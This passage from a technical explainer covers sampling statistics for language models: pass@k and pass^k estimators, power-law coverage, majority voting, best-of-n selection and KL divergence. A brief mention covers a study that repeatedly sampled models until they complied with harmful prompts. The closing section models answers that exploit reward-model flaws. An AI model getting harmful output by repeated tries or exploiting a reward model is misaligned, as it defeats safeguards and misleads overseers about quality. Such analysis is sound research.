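C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The formula therefore gives the share of groups of k attempts that include at least one success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, there are 45 pairs, and 21 of them consist of two failures. The estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53 per cent, while the biased method gives 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent.

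The new estimate is right on average as long as k is no larger than n, but it can be far off for a single task. For example, when k equals n, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. To reduce this noise, Chen and colleagues took 200 samples per problem, used values of k up to 100, and averaged over all the problems.

### From Codex to 10,000 attempts

Chen and colleagues used pass@k to test Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on public code. They used HumanEval, a set of programming problems that Karan and Du later used for power sampling. An attempt succeeded if the program passed unit tests, which run it and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2 per cent with 100.

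The problems varied widely in difficulty. In three examples from Chen and colleagues, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, the chance of solving the second problem at least once is 84 per cent, but with 100 attempts the chance of solving the hardest is only 39 per cent.

Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. For a smaller version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. A low temperature favours the most probable solution, but if that solution is wrong, the next 99 attempts will probably repeat it.

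In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the number of attempts to 10,000. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. This is pass@k averaged over a set of problems. The table shows some of their results next to the one for Codex.

| Model | Problems | Attempts per problem | Solved with one attempt | Solved with all attempts |
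|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | HumanEval | 100 | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | MATH (competition mathematics) | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |

The best system at the time solved 43 per cent of SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue, and a weaker model overtook it just by making more attempts. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6 per cent of the issues, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24 per cent.

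The pattern also held for newer models. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many small open base models solve nearly all the problems in common mathematics tests if they get 1,024 attempts at each. To find harder problems, the researchers filtered 53,682 competition problems in several stages, leaving 41 that none of 11 base models, with up to 8 billion parameters, solved in 1,024 attempts. For each of these, at least one of two stronger models, o4-mini and GPT-5-Mini, gave the right answer within two attempts. Researchers use such problems to test whether further training adds new abilities to a base model.

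An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a search engine. What it can achieve over repeated attempts also depends on how many times it may use its tools in each one. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, vary both numbers. Their example is a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to look up the film to learn who directed it, then look up the director. If it can search only once per attempt, another attempt just repeats the first search, and the agent still has to guess the nationality.

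### Why the average failure rate falls slowly

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often follows a power law in the number of attempts. This is odd, because if each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true.

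How quickly a model's average failure rate falls with repeated attempts depends on whether some problems in a test are much harder than others. Consider two tests on which a model solves half of the problems with one attempt. In the first, it has a 50 per cent chance on every problem, so the average failure rate after k independent attempts is 1/2^k. In the second, its chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, so the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), which falls much more slowly.

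| Attempts | Failure rate if every problem has p = 0.5 | Failure rate if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.10% |

In the second test, the model quickly solves all but the hardest problems. After 1,000 attempts, it has almost certainly solved every problem with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, and most of those still unsolved have a chance of about one in 1,000 or less. The probability that each of these remains unsolved also falls exponentially with more attempts, but so slowly that it takes thousands of attempts to notice. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many problems have a chance of success close to zero.

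Let f(p) be the density of success rates p over the problems in the test. The average failure rate after k attempts is then an integral over p.

average failure = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is tiny unless p is close to zero, so the integral depends almost entirely on small values of p. For those values, (1 − p)^k is approximately e^(−kp). If f(p) is also approximately A × p^(b−1) near zero, where A and b are positive constants, then substituting u = kp gives p^(b−1) dp = k^(−b) u^(b−1) du, and the factor k^(−b) comes out of the integral.

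average failure ≈ A k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = A Γ(b) k^(−b)

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on k, so the average failure rate falls as k to the power −b. The evenly spread test has A = 1 and b = 1, which gives 1/k, in line with the table. If b is 0.5, more of the success rates are close to zero, and reducing failures tenfold takes 100 times as many attempts.

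Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this kind of density near zero. They tested the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models, and on data from a 2024 study in which Hughes and colleagues repeatedly tried to get models to comply with 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts. The average failure rate followed a power law for most models, but for Llama 3 8B Instruct it fell faster. That model complied with every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so none of its success rates were close to zero.

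The exponent b depends on the test as much as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because people design benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty and because researchers are more likely to write about such a striking pattern. The curve may also stop following the power law, even after a good fit. If a model has practically no chance of solving 5 per cent of the problems, its failure rate levels off at 5 per cent.

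Forecasts are difficult because a problem with a success rate far below 1/n will probably show no success in n attempts, so the data contain little information about the part of the density that matters most. To estimate that part, Schaeffer and colleagues assume a shape for the density and fit it to the counts of successes. On artificial data with a known exponent, their error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the coverage curve. With real data, the forecast's accuracy depends on whether the assumed shape is right.

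### What does a success in k attempts prove?

One genuine success in k attempts proves that a model can solve a problem, but k failures don't prove that it can't. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36 per cent chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, so the same models might solve some of the 41 problems in MATH-Beyond if given more attempts.

The claim that a model "can produce" a text is informative only if it specifies a number of attempts, because a model can produce any text unless truncation removes some tokens. Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited samples, such a model would solve every problem. Their paper's title refers to the monkeys that eventually type any given text if they hit keys at random forever. If the only solution to a problem has a surprisal of 200 bits, the model needs about 10⁶⁰ attempts on average, more than anyone will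 ever make.

Zhai and colleagues define an agent's *capability boundary* as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that set includes every problem whose answer the agent can write down, both before and after any training. In their experiments, they counted the problems an agent solved within 64 attempts, with at most five searches per attempt. This count is useful, but it may change with 640 attempts.

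A success may also be a lucky guess. Ten random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options have a 94 per cent chance of including the right answer. The answer to every AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including it. Solving nearly every AIME problem at least once in 1,024 attempts is therefore much weaker evidence of mathematical ability than it looks.

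Guessing could also account for part of the 57 per cent on MATH achieved by Pythia-160M, a tiny model by today's standards, because Brown and colleagues checked only the final answers. On CodeContests, where the answer is a whole program and much harder to guess, neither it nor the seven other Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. This may also be partly because the models had seen too little code in training, as Brown and colleagues suspect.

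A correct answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the expected answer to a school word problem. The reasoning was valid in 96 of them and invalid in 6. The other 3 were for a problem whose official answer was wrong, so the model's mistake was counted as a success. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so it was counted as failing the problem. Most of the successes on these easy word problems came from valid reasoning, but the results don't cover Pythia's answers or harder mathematics, where valid solutions are rarer and lucky ones could make up a larger share.

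### Finding the successful attempt

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, but a user needs to know which one. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the result when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best sample. In some fields, a program can make this choice. Unit tests check code, and a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof.

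Most of the benefit of repeated attempts can disappear without a checker. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem on MATH from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They also tested methods that choose a single answer by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers. The accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent, because the correct answers to the additional problems were so rare that the methods almost never picked them.

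A faulty checker becomes a bigger problem as the number of attempts grows. If a checker wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 1,000, a single attempt will rarely produce a false success, but 1,000 failed attempts will produce at least one 63 per cent of the time. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass or fail on the same code. Two of these issues involved Python sets, which have no fixed order, so a solution that didn't sort the items could still pass by chance.

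Checkers also reject correct attempts, which makes pass@k too low. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, at least one official correct solution failed the tests, in some cases because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe seven ways programs misread mathematical answers. For example, if a model writes 20 and then corrects it to 25, a program that reads only the first number marks the answer wrong. In part to avoid such errors, the researchers kept only problems with whole-number answers, which are easier to check than formulas but also easier to guess.

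### Succeeding every time

Retrying is little help to a customer whose refund went to the wrong account, so for some tasks it matters how consistently an agent succeeds. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k independent attempts succeed, which is p^k for a single task with success rate p. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a nearly 100 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts (pass@8), but only a 43 per cent chance of eight successes (pass^8). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the measure to τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents follow a company's rules in conversations with users. If c of n attempts succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes.

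This estimate is correct only as an average over many experiments or many tasks, and it is a poor forecast for one task when k is close to n. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. The paper interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. With ten trials, the estimate of pass^8 is 0 for seven successes or fewer, 2.2 per cent for eight, 20 per cent for nine and 100 per cent for ten.

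Averages over many tasks are more informative than results on a single task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts per task. After each attempt, a program checked whether the right records had changed and nothing else had.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
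| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5 per cent of the tasks (its pass^20) and failed often on the others. If it had had the same 66.5 per cent chance on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4 per cent of the tasks at least once, but only about a tenth of all tasks every time. One attempt per task would have shown only that Qwen3.8-27B succeeds about half the time.

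As with coverage curves, the averages depend on how much the tasks differ. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets one task 75 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent of the time. It succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts at the first and 80 per cent at the second, so its average success rate is 35 per cent. Its chance of at least one success in three attempts at the same task (pass@3) is 61 per cent, and its chance of three successes (pass^3) is 13 per cent. For an agent with a 35 per cent chance on both tasks, these figures are 73 and 4 per cent. Differences between tasks thus make retries less useful and consistent success more common than one would expect from the average success rate alone.

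The gap between the two measures is large in other tests of recent agents too. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that coding agents' scores are two to three times lower when all three attempts have to succeed than when one is enough. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) compares agents on analytical tasks that require them to continue, change course or stop. On the tasks that required a change of course, 11 of the 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any task, and the best agent did so on only 11 per cent. On the tasks where the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 as pass@3, so it was right all three times or wrong all three times on each task. An agent with a small gap between pass@k and pass^k is therefore consistent, but it may be consistently wrong.

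Both measures assume that every attempt starts from the same conditions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. Li and colleagues restore all the records before each attempt, but a business can't do that after an agent has cancelled the wrong booking. The agent's next attempt would start from a damaged state, and its chance of success could be lower than pass@k assumes. The business may not know it needs to try again. In Li and colleagues' tests, many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records that didn't complete the task.

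## When is a majority vote better than one answer?

When no program can check the answers, a user can still sample several and take the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues named this method *self-consistency* in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). A program samples many chains of thought for the same question, discards the reasoning and counts the final answers. People usually call this a majority vote, although the winning answer may have fewer than half of the votes.

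One problem asks for the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, if he stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain of thought subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Both reached the correct answer, 25. Wang and colleagues expected correct chains of thought to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a vote among 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 per cent with greedy decoding to 74.4 per cent.

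### The most probable answer

A majority vote estimates which answer has the highest total probability, summed over all the texts that end in it. In the toy model of two-token texts, if the last letter is the answer, x has probability 0.60, y has 0.22 and z has 0.18, so x almost always wins with enough votes.

The most probable answer may not be the one in the most probable text. If the answer were the first letter instead, a would win the vote with 0.60 of the probability, although the most probable text, bx, begins with b. In a real model, a correct answer may have thousands of possible derivations, each with a tiny probability, while a wrong answer has one standard derivation that is more probable than any one of them.

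Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its whole text, which lowered PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K to 59.9 per cent. Like the weighted outcome shares in Forking Paths Analysis, this vote counts each text's probability twice, once in sampling and again in weighting. A text with 10 bits less surprisal than another gets about a thousand times its weight, so one short text can outvote the other 39. Adjusting the weights for length made them nearly equal, and accuracy was 74.1 per cent, about the same as with a plain vote.

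The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It can't count votes among 40 different essays.

### When do more votes help?

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. A majority vote over three of the model's answers is right if at least two of them are right.

P(vote is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

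Voting makes the answer the model already favours more likely to be chosen, whether that answer is right or wrong. If each independent answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote of three is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. If the chance is 40 per cent, a vote of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2 per cent.

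With more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the probability. Suppose it has 40 per cent and six wrong answers have 10 per cent each. A vote among 100 samples then almost always picks the right answer. But if one wrong answer has 50 per cent and another has 10, the same vote is right only about 14 per cent of the time, while a single sample is right 40 per cent of the time. The right answer therefore has to be more probable than each wrong answer, but it can be less probable than all of them combined.

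Accuracy rises steadily with the number of votes if the right answer is the most probable one on every question. Most tests also contain questions where it isn't, so accuracy may not rise steadily, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the common view that it does. The table shows a test with two possible answers per question. The model has an 85 per cent chance of answering correctly on 60 per cent of the questions and a 40 per cent chance on the rest.

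| Votes | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | All questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 29.0% | 70.9% |
| 101 | about 100% | about 2% | about 61% |

After five votes, the model gets nearly all the easy questions right, so more votes improve accuracy little on those and keep lowering it on the hard ones. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) analyses mixtures of this kind and derives a formula for the best number of votes, up to rounding, which gives 5.2 here.

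The same rise and fall appeared in real tests with GPT-3.5, including one in which the model judged 500 factual claims. On one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34 per cent of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56 per cent of the time. A vote among 100 samples would get this claim right about 1 per cent of the time.

Voting can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions even when it raises average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond from two small models that don't reason at length before answering. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions, but average accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered the chance on 65.7 per cent of them, and the average rose from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent. The average can rise because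 a question that the model gets right 10 per cent of the time can lose only 10 points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70. Voting is therefore still the better choice for someone who cares about the total score. Llama's result is less surprising given that its accuracy without voting was close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing.

### Spending the samples better

A program can stop voting once the leading answer is very unlikely to lose. *Fork-Think with Confidence* tested a 2023 method of this kind, adaptive self-consistency, on DeepSeek-8B, a small reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, the method used 42.1 million tokens and scored 67.1 per cent, while a full vote among 32 samples used 72.4 million and scored 66.9 per cent. But with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, accuracy fell from 67.3 to 58.1 per cent.

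Fork-Think saves tokens by starting the branches later, so the model writes their shared beginning only once. It writes up to 2,048 tokens with greedy decoding, picks one forking point in this text, draws 32 continuations from there and takes a vote.

| Model on GPQA Diamond | One sample | Vote among 32 | Fork-Think | Change in tokens against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 62.1% | 63.2% | −27% |
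| DeepSeek-8B | 60.8% | 66.9% | 62.1% | −25% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 53.9% | 67.3% | 70.1% | −3% |

Voting still helps these newer models, by 6 to 13 points over one sample. Fork-Think roughly matches voting on two of them but loses most of the gain on DeepSeek-8B. One risk of a shared beginning is that any mistake in it carries over to all 32 continuations. *Fractured Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which all samples succeed or fail together, so a thousand are no better than one. Drawing several final answers from the same finished chain of thought comes close to this.

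Fork-Think probably doesn't find the points where the model is uncertain. Its printed formula averages the log-probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each position and picks the position with the lowest average. The average is −2.3 when the ten tokens are equally probable, but −8.3 when one has 99.91 per cent and the other nine have 0.01 per cent each, so the formula tends to pick positions where the model is almost certain. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, DeepSeek-8B scored 86.0 per cent with this rule, with the opposite rule and with an ordinary vote. The savings probably come from sharing the beginning of the answer between branches, and the choice of forking point may matter little.

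Another approach gives more weight to the samples in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven such methods with a plain vote among eight samples, using eight open models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than the plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5 per cent of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right only 56.3 per cent of the time. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends separately counting *rescues*, which replace a wrong answer with a right one, and *regressions*, which do the reverse. A method with many rescues does not improve accuracy if it causes as many regressions.

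### Is agreement evidence that an answer is right?

If 48 of 50 samples give the same answer, the model probably gives that answer a probability above 85 per cent. More samples would measure this probability more precisely, but they can't show whether the answer is true. How likely it is to be true depends on how often the model puts this much probability on a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy rose together on GSM8K and suggested using agreement as a measure of confidence. Later studies tested this on harder questions. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Zhang, Gondara and Novikova asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and mostly measured whether rewording or rearranging a question changed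 the answer.

| Model | Test | Right overall | Right where agreement was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Finance questions | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA Diamond | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 37% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | GPQA Diamond | 31% | 29% |

The last two rows come from Bahuguna, who counted agreement of at least 75 per cent as high, while the other two studies used a threshold of 0.8. Answers with high agreement were right 94 per cent of the time in one setting and only slightly more than half the time in another. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did but were no more accurate, so their consistency was no reason to trust them more. Ding's participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun with fixed versions gave the same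 pattern.

Low agreement is a more useful warning. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 34 per cent of the answers with low consistency were wrong, compared with 6 per cent of those with high consistency. But about nine in ten answers had high consistency, so someone who checked only the others would miss 60 per cent of the errors.

Samples can agree on a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the question. Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options and found that part of the agreement depended on their position. If a model tends to pick option C, its samples will agree on C whatever answer is listed there.

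Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both wrong on 282 of their 4,264 shared items, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. Some of this overlap must come from questions that are hard for any model, but Ding also found signs that GPT and Claude models choose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

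A model can get the same question wrong repeatedly because it holds a fixed false belief or because it is guessing. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of agents that process mortgage applications, has two sets of documents for each question. GPT-5.5 was 6.8 times as likely to answer wrongly on the second set if it had been wrong on the first than if it had been right, and a Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely. The paper attributes most errors to false beliefs, but a model that knew the easy answers and guessed at random on the hard questions would also fail repeatedly on the hard ones. Telling these explanations apart requires checking whether the wrong answers are the same.

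Althoubi made this check with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a written chain of thought. He calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question match. This rate is 17 per cent in the earlier example with six equally probable wrong answers and 72 per cent in the one with a dominant wrong answer. Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 65 to 77 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond. When these models are wrong after reasoning, they are therefore more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, which makes the error harder to outvote.

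Reasoning also made such cases rarer. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and on MATH500 a vote among eight samples removed about a quarter of a single sample's errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The study took only eight samples per question, so it can't show how larger votes would compare.

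### What do a vote and a pass@k score show?

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can only rise with more attempts, but the accuracy of a majority vote can fall. On the factual claim that GPT-3.5 judged correctly 34 per cent of the time, pass@10 is 98 per cent, but a vote among 100 samples is nearly always wrong. Pass@k matters when someone can check the answers, and the accuracy of the vote matters when they can't.

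When a model guesses at random on a question with four options, pass@k rises quickly as k grows, but a majority vote among the guesses is still right only 25 per cent of the time. A high voting score on such a test is therefore better evidence of knowledge than a high pass@k. A low voting score doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because a right answer with 34 per cent of the probability can lose to a more common wrong one.

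Improving pass@k doesn't necessarily make a majority vote more accurate. Liao and colleagues cut each chain of thought at 16 points and drew a final answer from each point, which raised pass@k more per token than drawing more complete chains did. But extra answers that are only occasionally right raise pass@k without changing which answer wins the vote, so this result alone doesn't show that users without a checker would get better answers.

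## What does choosing the best of several samples do to the distribution?

In *best-of-n*, a program scores each sample and keeps the one with the highest score. This works for essays and summaries, which a majority vote can't choose between. The model still writes every text the user sees, but some texts appear much more often than in ordinary sampling. KL divergence measures how far the distribution has moved.

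### KL divergence

Bogdan and colleagues used KL divergence to measure the effect of a sentence. It is the average of log(q/p) over texts, weighted by q, where p is a text's original probability and q is its new probability.

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x) / p(x))

Suppose a change to a model raises the probability that it answers "yes" from 50 to 90 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. One nat is 1.44 bits, so this is 0.53 bits.

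The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one depends on the direction of the change. Moving from 90–10 to 50–50 gives 0.51 nats, while moving from 50–50 to 90–10 gives 0.37. The divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to a text that was impossible before, but choosing among a model's own samples cannot cause that.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is the simplest kind of selection. A program draws complete texts until one meets a condition and discards the rest. In the toy model of two-token texts, suppose the program keeps only texts that end in *x*. These have a total probability of 0.60. After rescaling, *ax* has a probability of 0.24/0.60 = 0.4 and *bx* has 0.36/0.60 = 0.6.

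Every surviving history becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/0.60, so the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is log(1/0.60).

KL = ln(1/P) = −ln P, where P is the original probability of meeting the condition

With P = 0.60, the condition moves the distribution by −ln 0.60 = 0.511 nats, and the program needs 1/P = 1.67 attempts on average. A condition that only one text in 100 meets moves the distribution by 4.6 nats and takes 100 attempts on average.

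No other way of guaranteeing a final x changes the distribution less than rejection sampling. A program that always returned *bx* would guarantee it too, but with a divergence of −ln 0.36 = 1.02 nats, twice that of rejection sampling. Rejection sampling has a smaller divergence because it preserves the proportions among the surviving histories, so *ax* and *bx* still occur in a ratio of two to three.

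Keeping only the finished texts that end in x also changes the distribution of the first token. The probability of starting with *a* falls from 0.6 to 0.4, because texts that start with *a* are less likely than the others to end in x.

Truncation sampling applies the same operation to single tokens. If nucleus sampling keeps 96 per cent of the probability at a step, that step adds −ln 0.96 ≈ 0.04 nats of KL divergence, and 100 such steps add 4.1 nats.

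### The best of n samples

Best-of-n has no fixed condition to meet. A program draws n texts independently and returns the one with the highest score. Let F be the share of the model's samples that score lower than a particular text. That text wins if it comes up in one of the n draws and the other n − 1 samples all score lower. If no two samples ever tie, its new probability is therefore

q(y) = n × p(y) × F^(n−1)

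With n = 16, a text at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as probable, and one at the 95th percentile becomes 7.4 times as probable. A text at about the 83rd percentile keeps its original probability, and one at the median becomes about 1/2,000 as probable.

The divergence is the average of ln(n × F^(n−1)) over the winners. F is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for ordinary samples, so for the winners it has density n × F^(n−1), and the average of ln F is −1/n. This gives

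KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The *win rate* is the chance that the best of n samples scores higher than one new sample. The n samples and the new one are n + 1 independent texts, each equally likely to score highest. The new sample scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1), so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate against one sample |
|---|---|---|
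| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rate measures how often the score improves, not by how much. It also relies only on the score used to select the sample, so a 94 per cent win rate doesn't show whether readers would agree with the choice.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence formula is only an upper bound, although many papers use it as if it were exact. It overstates the divergence when the same text can come up more than once among the n samples. In their example, a model has two equally probable outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for 16 samples and keeps growing as n increases.

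When the same text can be drawn more than once, its probability of being chosen is the chance that all n samples score no higher than it does, minus the chance that they all score lower. Suppose a judge ranks the toy model's five histories, from worst to best, as *ay*, *az*, *bx*, *ax* and *by*. Under best-of-16, *by* rises from 4 to 48 per cent and *ax* from 24 to 52 per cent, while *bx* falls from 36 to 0.5 per cent. The exact divergence from the original distribution is 1.56 nats.

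Beirami and colleagues also show that if no text has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 16 samples and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long texts but not for one-word answers, which can have high probabilities.

### How close is this to the best possible selection?

A different way to favour high scores is *exponential reweighting*, which multiplies each text's probability by e^(c × score) and rescales. The constant c sets how strong the preference is. Karan and Du's power distribution is the special case where the score is the logarithm of the text's probability.

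Exponential reweighting gives the highest average score possible at a given KL divergence. As with the power distribution, nobody can compute it exactly for a real model, but best-of-n needs only n samples and their scores.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares best-of-n with the distribution that has the highest win rate at the same divergence. That distribution reweights each text by e^(cF), where F is the text's rank rather than its raw score. Best-of-n falls short of the optimal win rate by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest for two samples, where best-of-n reaches 66.7 per cent and the optimum is 67.6. For 16 samples, at a divergence of 1.84 nats, the gap is about a hundredth of a point. Rejection sampling does worse at that divergence, with a win rate of 92 per cent.

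The match is close because best-of-n weights texts almost exponentially in F near the top of the ranking, where nearly all the winners come from. It multiplies a text's probability by n × F^(n−1), which equals n × e^((n−1) ln F), and ln F is almost the same as F − 1 when F is near 1.

When the preference is expressed in raw scores instead of ranks, its strength, c, grows much more slowly than n. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses strong assumptions to derive an approximation in which c grows roughly with the square root of ln n, so going from 16 samples to 256 makes the preference only about 40 per cent stronger.

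"Optimal" here means the best trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, and it isn't obvious that KL divergence is the right measure of how much the model has changed. Beirami and colleagues give the usual justification, that a model close to the original probably keeps most of its abilities. Gui and colleagues are more doubtful, because in their experiments with models trained towards a preference, the length of the answers varied widely in ways that the estimated divergence did not reflect. The size of the KL divergence doesn't always match how noticeable a change is to a reader.

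### What happens when the score is wrong?

So far we have treated the score as accurate. For essays and chat answers, it usually comes from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers makes the reward model's errors matter more, because it favours answers the model overrates as well as answers that are good.

Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of any gain in score is then a gain in quality, and the other half is error. The best of 16 samples has a score about 2.5 above average, but its quality is only about 1.25 above average. More samples still give better answers on average.

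Quality falls only if the highest scores in particular are misleading. Suppose an answer's score is its percentile, from 0 to 1, and its quality equals its score, except that the top 5 per cent of answers exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worthless.

| Samples | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
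| 64 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

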